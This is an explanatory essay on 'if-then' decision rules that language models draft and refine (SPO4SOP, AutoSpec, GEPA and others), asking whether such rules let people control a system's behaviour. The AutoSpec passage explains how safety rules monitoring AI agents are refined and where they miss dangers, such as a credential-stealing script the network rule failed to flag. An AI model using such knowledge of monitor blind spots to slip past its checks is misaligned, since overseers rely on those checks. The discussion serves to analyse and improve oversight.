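# Do readable decision rules evolved by language models give people control over a model's behaviour?

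## What are LLM-evolved decision rules, and what would count as control over them?

LLM-evolved decision rules are "if this, then do that" statements that a large language model (LLM) drafts and revises, and that a computer system then follows to decide cases. A language model is a program that continues text. If the text describes a task and gives some worked examples, the continuation can be a rule, a line of code or a verdict on a new case. The rules evolve when the model proposes a small change, a program scores the changed rules on cases with known answers, and the change stays if the score is good enough. Researchers have built such systems to moderate posts, check consumer contracts, predict which patients will return to hospital, find personal details in court decisions and screen the founders of start-ups.

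Much of the interest in these systems is about how much control people have over them. An alternative method, whole-prompt optimisation, rewrites a model's entire prompt (the instruction text that the model continues) and scores each version as a whole. Advocates of separate rules say that people can read, compare and overrule them in ways they can't with an optimised block of text.

### Rules, rule sets and edits

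A condition-action rule names a situation and the decision or action to take in it. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) writes the plainest form as "if P(x) then A else B", where x is the case, P is a condition that is true or false of it, and A and B are the possible answers. Following the rule means testing whether P holds, then giving the matching answer. Rules that models write for real tasks usually have limits too. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models learn rulebooks from labelled documents, and a rule has a trigger, exceptions and examples. One rule predicts that a cancer patient will return to hospital if the patient went home while the disease was unstable or under intensive treatment. Its exceptions cover stable patients who have not begun cancer treatment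 and have no new complications.

A rule set is all the rules in force, with their order of priority if they have one. Some order is necessary because two rules can fit the same case. In an ordered list, the first rule that fits determines the label. Zhou and colleagues use an unordered set, in which each rule either gives its own label or abstains. The result is the highest-priority label given, or a default label if every rule abstains.

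Suppose a shop automates its returns desk with three rules. The desk refuses final-sale items, replaces items that arrived damaged, and refunds unopened items within 30 days of purchase. It checks the rules in that order, and staff handle any case that fits none of them. A customer then sends back a final-sale lamp that arrived cracked. The final-sale rule applies first, so the desk refuses the return. The manager thinks this is unfair and changes the final-sale rule.

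| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Final-sale rule | If the item is a final-sale purchase, refuse the return. | If the item is a final-sale purchase **and did not arrive damaged**, refuse the return. |
| Damage rule | If the item arrived damaged, replace it. | No change |
| Refund rule | If the item is unopened and the purchase is at most 30 days old, refund it. | No change |
| Final-sale lamp, arrived cracked | Refuse | Replace |
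| Final-sale kettle, sealed and intact | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ordinary mug, arrived chipped | Replace | Replace |

A rule edit adds, deletes, narrows, widens or reorders one rule in a rule set. The manager has narrowed the final-sale rule, so the damage rule now applies to the cracked lamp. She could have reached the same decisions by moving the damage rule to the top without rewording any rule. Anyone comparing two versions of a rule set therefore has to work out what a change does as well as see where it is.

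In an evolved rule set, a language model would normally have drafted that edit. The optimiser model proposes edits while the rules are being developed. At the returns desk, it would receive a batch of past returns that the desk had decided wrongly, including the lamp, and might suggest the same exception. The executing model applies the rules, or answers questions they contain, when a case arrives, and it can be a different model. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) used Google's Gemini 4 Argon to write content moderation rules and the lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to apply them. The optimiser model had no role once the rules were in use. A person can also step in with an override, which is a change to a rule or a decision that should prevail over what the system would otherwise do.

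### Three ways to carry out the rules

The same rule set can run in three quite different forms.

- **Program code.** The optimiser model writes each rule as a piece of software, which then runs without any language model. Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, had a model write Python rules about start-up founders, such as whether a founder attended a top-50 university and had already sold a company or taken one public. A statistical formula then weighs all the rules that match. Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026), in *RuleChef*, used text-matching patterns to find names, dates and case numbers in court decisions. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) extends the approach to complete classifiers in code.
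- **A tree of questions that a model answers.** Gao, Ding and Sun (2026), in *SemTree*, break a decision into plain-language questions, each with written criteria for "yes", "no" and "unknown". The executing model answers one question at a time, and an ordinary program uses the answer to choose the next question or the final decision.
- **Text in a model's prompt.** The executing model receives the rules and the case together and continues the text with a verdict. In the system of Badhe and Tiwari, the prompt holds an official policy and ten or eleven learned rules, each with a trigger, a "do not apply when" limit and a verdict.

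The manager's edit is easy to make in any of these forms. In code, it is a check of the field where the shop records damage on arrival. In a tree, it is a new question beneath "Is this a final-sale purchase?". In a prompt, it is five extra words. The forms differ in where the judgement about damage takes place. The code relies on what someone entered in the field. In the tree, a model judges damage as a separate question and the program does the rest. With a prompt, the model judges damage, recalls the order of the rules and chooses the outcome in one pass, and nothing outside the model makes it do those steps separately.

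### Readable, inspectable and controllable

A rule set is readable if people understand its sentences, inspectable if they can trace a decision to a rule, and controllable if an edit has the intended effect. A rule set can have these properties separately, but writers on the subject often conflate them.

Readability depends on size as well as wording. Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that "interpretability" covers several ideas. One is that a person can take in a whole model and step through its calculations in reasonable time. Another is that each part has an intuitive explanation. The returns desk meets both standards, but a desk with three thousand rules, each as clear as the damage rule, would meet only the second. Lipton concluded that an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

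Inspection starts from a single decision. Gao and colleagues describe a rule that bans claims of increased height in shop listings but exempts wording about children's development. Their system let through an advertisement for a seaweed calcium product that promised height growth. The recorded path showed that the model had correctly identified the height claim but had then answered "yes" to the question about the exemption, with a probability of 0.51, although the listing mentioned no child. A reviewer could correct that answer and rerun the rest of the tree.

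Tracing a decision to a rule is less reliable when the rules are text in a prompt, because the usual evidence is a rule citation, the executing model's own statement of which rule it applied. Badhe and Tiwari obtained citations for at least 88% of test cases on each of their benchmarks, but describe them as self-reports rather than proof of what caused the decision. They also found that editing or removing a rule mainly changed decisions in cases where the model had cited it, so the citations are still useful evidence.

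Neither property guarantees that an edit will work. Zhou and colleagues use their rulebook to train a small, cheap model. A larger model uses the rulebook to reason about cases, and the small model learns from that reasoning. Further training then takes the small model beyond the rulebook, and it classifies new documents without the rules in its prompt. People can still read the rulebook as an account of what the system learned, but editing it would not change the small model until someone repeated the training.

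In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint about research that explains how neural networks work. They want researchers to judge an explanation by the decisions and interventions it makes possible, and their checklist includes targeted effects that do not degrade a model's other capabilities. Applying that standard to decision rules would mean editing a rule and measuring the effect, because a survey of whether people found the rules clear would not measure it.

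### A test of control

Having control over a rule set means being able to make an edit that changes the targeted cases as intended, leaves the others unchanged, and still works when the model is replaced.

The first two conditions have a precedent in knowledge editing, the practice of changing particular facts inside a trained model. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) sets out three measures used in that field. Reliability means that the edited model gives the new answer to the question, and generalizability means that it also does so when the question is reworded. Locality means that its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Reliability and generalizability cover the intended cases, and locality covers the rest. The measures do not cover replacing the model, because a knowledge edit exists only inside one model. Written rules can be kept when the model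 that applies them is replaced, and their owners will often want to keep them.

A fix is a case that an edit turns from wrong to right, and a regression is a case that it turns from right to wrong. The change in accuracy is the number of fixes minus the number of regressions, divided by the number of cases. When Badhe and Tiwari added ten learned rules to a hate-speech policy, accuracy on 500 test posts rose from 60.2% to 68.6%. The rules produced 79 fixes and 37 regressions, but the accuracy figures alone don't show that any correct decisions were lost. Accuracy also rises when an edit improves cases its author did not mean to change. Control is a stricter standard because it requires the edit to do what she asked.

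The returns desk manager must first decide which cases she wants to change. "Final-sale items that arrived damaged" clearly includes the cracked lamp and a vase that came in two pieces. It is less clear whether it includes a radio that looks perfect but won't switch on, and she can't test whether the edit handled the radio properly until she decides. She then needs a batch of returns that she has decided to include, described in customers' own words, all of which should now end in a replacement.

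For the second condition, she needs returns whose outcome should stay the same. The desk should still refuse sealed final-sale kettles and handle ordinary returns as before. The most useful cases lie close to the new boundary, such as an undamaged jacket in a torn box or a plate that the customer dropped a week after delivery. If the desk runs on code and the damage field is accurate, the edit passes by logic alone, because it can change only decisions on final-sale items marked as damaged. If a language model judges the damage, the same logic holds, but the model may count the torn box as damage. A changed outcome for the jacket would then be a regression, even though the rule is worded correctly.

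The third condition repeats the same trials with another executing model. The desk's first model may treat a torn box as mere packaging and its successor may treat it as damage, even though the rules have not changed. Gao and colleagues found that, on the same question and the same 5,243 cases, one model answered "yes" 199 times and another 2,156 times. When a new model answered the questions in a tree built around a different model's answers, the tree was right in 47.87% of test cases. A tree rebuilt for the new model and given extra questions was right in 67.70%. This result concerns whole trees rather than single edits, and rules sometimes transfer better. The moderation rules of Badhe and Tiwari also raised the scores of two models that had played no part in developing them. *From Failing to Passing* (2026), which evolved rules for rewording programming tasks, found some that emerged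 in every setting and others tied to one model, such as a formatting rule that only a smaller model needed.

A repair published by Kovács and colleagues illustrates this test on real data. They noticed that a rule for finding quantities in court decisions also matched case numbers such as "1432/03". They wrote one sentence of feedback on this rule and one on each of two other faulty rules, and a language model rewrote the code. The F1 score for quantities, which combines how many of the matches are right with how many of the true items the rules find, rose from 5.7 to 35.6 out of 100. This is a large improvement, but the rule is still weak. Among the types that received no feedback, dates stayed at 85.1 and demographic details fell from 40.4 to 37.7. Repeated runs of the system can differ by about three points, so the fall can't be confidently attributed to the edit. The finished rules run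 without a language model, so replacing the model doesn't affect them.

Researchers disagree about how often edits to evolved rules would meet all three conditions. Zhou and colleagues hold that people can edit a stand-alone rule "without re-validating the rest". *RLIE* (2025) describes explicit rule sets as more controllable, though putting the learned rules back into a prompt often gave mixed or worse results in its own experiments. *IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that plain-language instructions cannot guarantee compliance, because a factor can keep influencing a model's decisions after a person has told the model to ignore it.

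## How does a language model write, test and keep a rule edit?

A language model evolves a rule set in a loop. A program runs the current rules on cases with known answers and collects the errors. The optimiser model receives some of these errors and proposes rule edits. The program scores the edited rules, keeps an edit if the score improves, and starts again. The loop ends when the rules reach a target score, the rounds run out, or no edit improves the score.

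A person can also decide whether to keep a rule. In a program from *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a model drafts a rule from a sentence of policy, and a checker tests the draft on cases hidden from the model. If the draft fails, the model receives the checker's message and writes a corrected version. A draft that passes becomes a recommendation, which a person can adopt or ignore.

### Two rounds at the returns desk

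Suppose the shop collects 100 past returns for which staff have recorded the right outcome. The desk's three original rules decide 86 of them correctly. Eight of the 14 errors involve final-sale items that arrived broken, like the lamp. The desk refused these returns, but staff think it should have replaced the items. In the other six, the customer received the wrong item and opened it. No rule covers this, so the desk passed these returns to staff, who sent replacements.

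| Round | Proposed edit | Fixes | Regressions | Correct out of 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exempt items that arrived damaged from the final-sale rule | 8 | 3 | 91 | Keep |
| 1 | Delete the final-sale rule | 8 | 33 | 61 | Discard |
| 2 | Add a rule: if the customer received the wrong item, replace it | 6 | 0 | 97 | Keep |
| 2 | Limit the damage rule to damage that the listing did not mention | 0 | 0 | 91 | Discard |
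| 2 | Limit the new final-sale exemption to damage that the listing did not mention | 3 | 0 | 94 | Discard for now |

The first edit is the one the manager made by hand. It corrects the decisions on all eight broken items but causes three regressions. These are clearance goods that the shop had openly sold as scratched, and the desk had been right to refuse them. Because they count as damaged, the final-sale rule no longer applies to them, and the desk now replaces them under the damage rule. The loop still keeps the edit because the score rises from 86 to 91.

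In the second round, the optimiser model receives the three scratched items and the six wrong deliveries. Narrowing the damage rule alone does not fix the scratched items. The customers had opened them, so no other rule applies and the desk passes them to staff instead of refusing them. Narrowing the exemption does fix them, but the wrong-item rule gains more, so a loop that keeps one edit per round leaves the scratched items wrong until round three. A regression gate that allowed at most two regressions would have rejected the first edit, and the optimiser model would have had to produce a more careful one.

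### How SPO4SOP learns a rulebook

The rulebook that predicts hospital readmissions comes from EXTC (EXplainable Text Classifier), a system that Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Structured Prompt Optimization Meets Reinforcement Learning for Global and Local Interpretability*. Its first stage, SPO4SOP, uses structured prompt optimisation (SPO) to learn a standard operating procedure (SOP). The stage starts with no rules, so every document gets a default label such as "not readmitted". It then works through six batches of 30 labelled documents and treats two kinds of error differently.

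- **False coverage** means that a rule fires on a document and gives it the wrong label. The optimiser model reads the rule, the document and the correct label, and suggests exceptions. A second call rewrites the rule to include them. The prompt for this call says to keep the rule's label and its existing exceptions.
- **A blind spot** is a document that no rule fires on and for which the default label is wrong. The optimiser model describes the pattern that the rules missed. It then groups these descriptions by correct label and writes new rules for each group.

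The finished rules show traces of this process. The rule about cancer and transplant patients has five exceptions and four worked examples, and three of the examples are patients the rule should not apply to. One of them had received a kidney transplant long before and had mild kidney trouble that was improving. SPO4SOP collects such examples when a rule is wrongly applied during training. Repeatedly adding exceptions can also leave a rule with a misleading name. One rule for peer reviews predicts that a conference will reject a paper, but it is called "Positive-leaning Mixed Reviews Override Critique", which describes its exceptions.

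SPO4SOP doesn't replace an old rule as soon as it has a new version. Both go into a pool of candidates, and after each batch a search chooses at most eight rules from the pool. It looks for the set with the highest value of

macro-F1 − λ × (number of rules ÷ number of validation documents).

The 400 validation documents are labelled and kept apart from the training batches. For a single label, precision (P) is the share of the system's uses of that label that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of documents with that label that the system finds. F1 combines them as 2PR ÷ (P + R). Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Zhou and colleagues set λ to 1, so each additional rule has to raise macro-F1 by more than 0.0025 to be kept.

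### Why caching makes combinations cheap to test

With 20 candidate rules, the search has about 264,000 possible sets of up to eight rules to compare. Testing each set as a separate prompt on 400 documents would take more than 100 million model calls.

SPO4SOP avoids this by asking the executing model about one rule at a time. For each rule and document, the model says whether the rule applies, and the program stores the answer. Twenty rules and 400 documents need 8,000 calls. Suppose the pool holds two versions of a cancer rule and a rule about patients who go home with a catheter, all of which predict readmission:

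| Patient | Cancer rule, original | Cancer rule, with exception for stable disease | Catheter rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable cancer | Fires | Fires | Silent | Readmitted |
| Stable cancer | Fires | Silent | Silent | Not readmitted |
| Catheter after surgery | Silent | Silent | Fires | Readmitted |
| Routine recovery | Silent | Silent | Silent | Not readmitted |

Twelve calls fill the table, and arithmetic then gives the result of all eight possible rule sets. The revised cancer rule and the catheter rule together give the right answer for every patient. Adding the original cancer rule back would bring back the error on the patient with stable cancer. In general, the number of calls is the number of rules times the number of documents, however many combinations the search considers. The search extends the 15 best partial sets by one rule at a time, so it can miss the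 best combination.

The method depends on each rule giving the same answer whichever other rules are present. That is true when a program combines the stored answers, but it may not be when one prompt contains the whole rulebook, as in EXTC's next stage, because the wording of one rule could affect how the model reads another. The cached score doesn't measure any such effect.

Caching is also impossible when several rules shape a single output. In *When Rules Learn*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) evolved rules for rewording searches of Chinese court cases, such as a rule that adds synonyms for each legal concept. A model applies several of these rules to the same query, so each new combination needs a new run. At each of up to 500 steps, their optimiser model chose whether to write a rule, test a combination or remove a rule. The rules it wrote did not get steadily better, with good and bad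 ones appearing both early and late. The gains depended on how well the model chose combinations and discarded weak rules.

The strongest model that Tao and colleagues tried, gpt-oss-120b, found combinations of rules with an average recall of 61.55%. Three rules written by people reached 60.52%, and the three generated rules that did best when tested alone reached 60.94%. These gains are small, and the model sometimes removed rules that were nearly as good as the best ones it kept. The smallest model removed too few rules, ending with 38 on average when its instructions specified about six.

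### SPO4SOP against whole-prompt optimisation

Zhou and colleagues compared SPO4SOP with two whole-prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2. All three used the same 180 training documents and 400 validation documents, with OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini as the optimiser and gpt-4.1-mini as the executing model. The table shows macro-F1 on new documents and the cost of the search.

| Task | Plain prompt | GEPA | SPO4SOP | Cost of GEPA | Cost of SPO4SOP |
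|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a contract implies | 0.743 | 0.790 | 0.790 | $9.90 | $27.20 |
| Whether a conference accepted a paper | 0.789 | 0.790 | 0.795 | $8.20 | $13.40 |
| Whether a patient returned to hospital | 0.517 | 0.450 | 0.597 | $10.40 | $14.10 |

The methods tie on contracts. On peer reviews, SPO4SOP's advantage over even the plain prompt could be chance (p = 0.71). It wins clearly only on readmissions, and part of that win may come from the choice of score. GEPA and MIPROv2 maximised accuracy instead of macro-F1, because they need a separate score for each case and macro-F1 can only be calculated for a whole batch. Only 22% of the patients returned to hospital, so predicting that nobody returns gives 78% accuracy but a macro-F1 of about 0.44, close to GEPA's result. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that optimising different scores partly explains the gap. Each figure also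 comes from a single run. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that dividing a prompt into separate rules did not reduce performance on these tasks, though the search cost more than GEPA's.

EXTC trains a small model on a larger model's rule-guided reasoning. This small model does even better, with macro-F1 scores of 0.849, 0.825 and 0.652 on the three tasks. Its decisions match the rulebook's on 85% to 90% of test documents. Where they differ, the small model corrects about two of the rulebook's errors for every new error it introduces. The rulebook is therefore a good but incomplete description of the small model, which makes the final decisions.

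Some of what the small model learns can be added to the rulebook. Zhou and colleagues collect hard cases that the small model gets right and the larger model gets wrong even with the rules, then have a language model write new rules from the difference between the two. On the hardest readmission cases, these rules raised balanced accuracy (the average recall across the labels) from 0.437 with no rules to 0.505, which is still about the level of guessing.

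### AutoSpec's four edits

Free text gives an optimiser model almost unlimited ways to change a rule. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) allows only four. Its system, AutoSpec, maintains safety rules for AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a code interpreter or a robot's controls. Each rule has a trigger g, which selects the events to inspect, and a body φ, which lists the conditions that make an action unsafe. The conditions come from a library of 16 to 24 yes-or-no tests, such as whether a command deletes files. The system treats a run as unsafe if any rule in the full set, R, fires.

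| Edit | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Add a condition | (g, φ) ⇒ (g, φ ∧ p) | The rule fires only if p is also true. |
| Add an exception | (g, φ) ⇒ (g, φ ∧ ¬p) | The rule no longer fires when p is true. |
| Add a rule | R ⇒ R ∪ {(g, ψ)} | A new rule with body ψ joins the set, and the old rules stay as they were. |
| Relax a rule | (g, φ ∧ ℓ) ⇒ (g, φ) | The rule drops condition ℓ and fires more often. |

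The first two edits reduce false alarms, and the last two catch dangers that the rules missed. A logic solver called ILASP, not a language model, guides the search. Given the missed dangers and the false alarms, it finds the smallest combination of tests that is true of every missed danger and no false alarm. AutoSpec turns the tests in that combination into candidate edits and scores each one on all the labelled runs.

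Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that flags every network call. The rule flags nine harmless scripts that contact a package manager, a tool for installing software, so the first round adds an exception for package managers. The rule also misses a script that steals login details by a route the network test can't detect. The second round adds a rule for scripts that read login details and contact an outside computer.

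AutoSpec started with rules written by experts and raised F1 from 0.698 to 0.980 on 191 runs of agents that write code, and from 0.493 to 0.933 on 100 runs of simulated household robots. The paper describes these as held-out scores, meaning the runs played no part in the search. However, they are identical to the final scores on the runs used to refine the rules, and the reported errors for robots are consistent with a test on all 52 unsafe runs in the data. A separate experiment is a better guide, in which rules learned from 70% of the runs scored 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots on the other 30%, although the robot score is based on only about 30 runs.

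AutoSpec can combine several edits before it scores the result. When Ma and colleagues allowed only one edit at a time, F1 on the code runs fell from 0.98 to 0.72, and the search took ten rounds instead of four. Without the solver, F1 was 0.20. These scores come from the runs used for refinement, and the search began with a single rule that never fired, so they reflect how hard the search was rather than how well the rules would work on new cases. The one-edit limit probably lowered F1 because some repairs need two edits. A new rule may catch a danger but also raise many false alarms, which a second edit would remove. If the first edit lowers the score, a one-edit loop rejects it and never reaches the second.

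Combined edits make it harder to tell what each change did. For this reason, *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), which develops prompts for correcting grammar, allows only one change per round. Its instructions let the optimiser model either add one narrow rule or tighten an existing one, and require it to predict the effect and name an observation that would prove the rule wrong. Limiting each round to one change makes changes in the score easier to explain, but AutoSpec's result suggests that it can also prevent the search from finding some good rule sets. A system could search with combined edits and then test their parts separately before a person approves them.

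### Where the method came from

People were refining rules by correcting the rules' errors long before language models existed. In the late 1980s, Compton and Jansen developed ripple-down rules after maintaining an expert system for thyroid diagnosis. When a ripple-down system reached a wrong conclusion, an expert added an exception to the rule responsible. The exception could affect only cases that had reached that rule. The system also stored the case that prompted each correction and checked later rules against the stored cases.

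In 1987 Ronald Rivest described decision lists, which are ordered sets of rules, and programs such as CN2 soon learned if-then rules from labelled data. Zhou and colleagues prefer unordered sets because a rule in a list applies only if no rule above it does, so a rule far down the list depends on more conditions than are written in it.

In *EVOTER*, Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen (2022) borrow from biological evolution by breeding a population of rule sets. Two parent sets exchange rules or merge the conditions of rules that lead to the same action, and random mutations change a threshold, a condition or the order of the rules. The program rejects mutations that create contradictions, such as requiring a patient to be both over 65 and under 50. It also counts how often each rule applies and keeps inactive rules out of the next generation. A default rule applies when no other rule does.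 The default often evolves to be the most common action, with the other rules covering exceptions. When Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2025), in *Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription*, applied the method to diabetes treatment, one evolved rule contained a condition about race, which clinicians could examine or remove.

Language models propose rules based on the content of the cases, replacing the random mutation used earlier. In Hypotheses-to-Theories (2023), a model states rules while solving training problems, and the method keeps the rules that recur and lead to correct answers. HypoGeniC (2024) scores plain-language hypotheses on labelled examples and uses the examples they get wrong to write new ones. ExpeL (2023) gives an agent a list of lessons from past attempts, and a model can add lessons, edit them, or vote them up or down. Agentic Context Engineering (2025) keeps such lessons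 as separate items in a playbook.

The 2026 systems combine parts of all these methods. SPO4SOP and AutoSpec both repair a rule by adding exceptions, as ripple-down rules did. SPO4SOP also has a default label and a pool of competing candidates, which resemble EVOTER's default rule and population. Ripple-down rules protected stored cases by preventing an expert from adding a rule that changed their conclusions. SPO4SOP and AutoSpec lack this protection and will accept such a change if the total score goes up.

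### What the score rewards

Because the score determines which edits survive, choosing its formula is a policy choice. Accuracy favours correct decisions on the most common kind of case, while macro-F1 gives rare labels equal weight. The grammar project uses F0.5, a variant of F1 that favours precision. By the project's standard, a rule that makes 50 good corrections and 50 bad ones is worthless, while one that makes 30 good and five bad is a success. Kovács and colleagues set a looser limit by prompting a model that audits their rules to treat a rule as harmful when it has more than twice as many false matches as true ones.

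AutoSpec compares candidates on F1 first, then on precision, the number of unresolved errors and the number of rules. If two candidates have the same F1, the one with higher precision must have lower recall. The tie-break therefore selects the candidate that raises fewer false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. That may suit an agent that people would stop using if it interrupted them constantly, but it is a questionable default for a robot working near a stove. F1 also counts every missed danger equally, whether the agent deleted one file or a whole disk.

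None of these scores measures whether a rule is easy to understand. SPO4SOP penalises additional rules but not additional words, so it favours a few long rules over many short ones. A sixth exception can be added to an old rule without penalty. The scores also don't measure whether a rule's reasoning is sound. If the damaged items in the shop's 100 returns happened to be the glass ones, "replace glass items" would score as well as "replace damaged items".

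SPO4SOP can drop a rule for a rare situation. If the rule never fires on the 400 validation documents, it can't raise macro-F1, and SPO4SOP's formula penalises its presence. Kovács and colleagues tell their auditing model to keep rules with no matches, because the training data may be too small to contain the cases they are for. If the data included no returns of recalled batteries, a returns-desk rule about them would survive under this instruction but not under SPO4SOP's formula.

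## What does reading the rules reveal that reading an optimised prompt does not?

Anyone who knows the shop would reject the rule "replace glass items" on reading it, even if it scored as well as "replace damaged items" on the 100 past returns. The main reason to want readable rules is that people can catch mistakes like this. But optimised prompts are now usually written in readable English too, so readability alone is not a reason to prefer rules.

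### The case for separate rules

A rule's condition states which cases it covers, so a reader can ask whether those are the right cases. A reviewer can compare two versions of a rule set line by line and find the rule that changed. A program can count how often each rule applies and how often it is right, so people can trace correct and incorrect results to individual rules. They can also delete a bad rule without rewriting the others.

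A reviewer can learn a lot about each of Mahesh and colleagues' rules for screening start-ups. Their data cover 4,500 founders, 9% of whom succeeded. For each rule, a program calculates the coverage, which is the share of founders who match the rule, and the lift, which is the success rate of those founders divided by the overall rate of 9%.

| Rule | Coverage | Founders who match | Lift | Success rate of those founders |
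|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended a top-10 university | 11.91% | about 536 | 2.18 | about 20% |
| Has sold a company or taken one public | 3.16% | about 142 | 3.05 | about 27% |
| Has worked in technical security and is starting a security company | 0.38% | about 17 | 6.54 | about 59% |

The security rule has the highest lift, but that figure is based on about ten successes among 17 founders. The rule's coverage is also below the 1% minimum that Mahesh and colleagues set for keeping a rule. If a prompt only mentioned security experience in a paragraph about promising founders, a reviewer would not see any of these figures.

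In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) also measure what each feature contributes. A model writes ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a loan applicant has high revolving debt, and checks every case for them. Logistic regression then adds up the weights of the features that are present and picks a label. The program removes one feature at a time and records the change in accuracy. The optimiser model receives these results, with instructions to keep the essential features and replace the unnecessary ones.

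Mahesh and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their own system, arguing that because its decisions rest on explicit rules, "human feedback can be incorporated deterministically". If an analyst decides that a famous university should not count in a founder's favour, she can delete the university rule without relying on a model to interpret her wishes, and the rule will never apply again.

This is true of the rule, but the decision also depends on the formula that combines the rules. A founder can match a rule about past company sales, a rule about universities and a rule that requires both. If the analyst deletes the university rule and recalculates the weights, the combined rule can gain weight, and the founder's score may hardly change. Mahesh and colleagues report no experiment in which a person edits a rule, so their claim rests on the system's design.

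### How whole-prompt optimisation works

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which treats an instruction as a program to search for. One model proposes a pool of instructions, another follows each of them on test questions, and APE selects the instruction with the best score. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, which adds a memory to the search. OPRO shows the optimiser model its earlier instructions and their scores, sorted from worst to best, and asks for better ones.

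Two other methods guide the optimiser model with written criticism instead of scores alone. In ProTeGi (2023), a model describes what is wrong with a prompt and then edits the prompt to correct it. TextGrad (2024) applies this to systems with several parts by passing criticism of the final output back to the prompts that led to it. Both methods call this criticism a "gradient", borrowing the term from neural network training, where it means the numerical direction in which to adjust a model.

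Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, combined written criticism with an evolving pool of prompts. Each round has four steps:

1. The program picks a prompt from the pool. It chooses among prompts that have the best score on at least one validation case, and favours those that lead on many cases.
2. It runs the prompt on a small batch of training cases and records the model's reasoning, any use of tools, and feedback such as error messages.
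3. A model reads these records and rewrites the prompt.
4. The program runs the new prompt on the same batch. If the score improves, it tests the prompt on all the validation cases and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score. The selection rule in the first step keeps a prompt that is mediocre overall but solves a question no other prompt can, so that later prompts can build on it. Across six tasks, GEPA scored 6% higher on average than a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model itself, and it used up to 35 times fewer runs.

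GEPA's successors in 2026 mostly refine the optimiser model's input and how the search uses its budget. *AdaGEPA* (2026) deals with how feedback is allocated, and *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) aims to make the search more efficient. *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (2026) finds groups of similar cases on which the prompt makes many errors, and adds nearby cases that it handles correctly. The optimiser model then has to work out what separates the failures from the successes and propose an edit to one section of the prompt.

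### Gibberish and unexplained prompts

Some older optimisers produced text that nobody could review. AutoPrompt (2020) and RLPrompt (2022) built prompts from individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Their searches did not require the tokens to form a sentence, and the best prompts were often gibberish.

Optimisers that use a language model to write prompts usually produce fluent text, but people may still be unable to explain its effect. Yang and colleagues tested short instructions by giving them to Google's PaLM 2-L with a set of school mathematics problems.

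| Instruction | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| "Let's work this out in a step by step way…" | 58.8% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8% |
| "Break this down." | 79.9% |
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | 80.2% |

The instructions in the table are all easy to understand and ask for roughly the same thing. Yet the best scores more than 21 percentage points higher than the worst, and a careful reader could not have predicted the order. The instructions also apply to every problem, so a reviewer has no condition to check. Yang and colleagues used a version of PaLM 2-L, a 2023 model, without instruction training, so newer models may be less sensitive to such wording.

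GEPA's prompts are much more informative. Agrawal and colleagues give an example from a question-answering system that searches for documents twice. The starting prompt was one line asking for a search query based on the question and a summary of the first document. The optimised prompt explains that the first search often covers only one part of the question and that the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the prompt advises searching for the population of the Madeira archipelago. A reader can see why this advice would help and can guess that the training cases included a question about Madeira.

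### What counts as one edit

Some optimised prompts are effectively lists of rules. *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026) prints a prompt with headed items on completeness, repetition and conflicting constraints. One item covers requests that forbid something a normal answer needs, such as verbs. The model must obey the ban even if the grammar suffers, unless the answer would become unintelligible. This item has a condition, an action and an exception, like a rule in SPO4SOP's rulebook. Another item warns against endless loops such as repeating "Lost/Found", and seems to come from a single bad answer.

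Defenders of whole-prompt optimisation can argue that their prompts are as readable as any rule set. The remaining difference is how much text changes between one evaluation and the next.

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) traces how GEPA developed a prompt for mathematics problems. The one-line starting prompt scored 0.859 on the validation problems. The first rewrite added instructions to put only the final answer in a box and to prefer exact values to decimals, and the score rose to 0.8675. The second rewrite added a format for multiple-choice answers and reminders about different areas of mathematics, and the score rose to 0.9185. On new problems, the finished prompt raised the share of correct answers from 85.2% to 90.8%.

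Reading this prompt shows that three of the four additions concern the form of the answer, so part of the improvement may come from better formatting instead of better mathematics. But the scores don't show whether the multiple-choice format or the reminders produced the large gain in the second rewrite, because GEPA tested them together. Someone could find out by deleting each line in turn and running the problems again. Butler and colleagues test their features this way, and the same test can be used on a prose prompt.

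Conversely, a system can have separate rules and still change many at once. In each round, Butler and colleagues ask for a complete new set of ten features, and the program accepts or rejects the whole set. On a task that sorts online comments by emotion, seven of the ten final features were new, and accuracy rose from 34.7% to 41.0%. They leave changing individual features to future work. Dividing the text into rules makes it easy to test one change at a time, but people still have to design the search to do so.

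### What readers can catch

Readers are good at spotting instructions that fit only the training cases. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, used GEPA to improve an agent that does difficult command-line tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after one round of optimisation on 12 tasks, and to 195 after a second that added ten more tasks. The new text consisted of named lessons about particular tasks, and some of it appeared to contain details copied from them.

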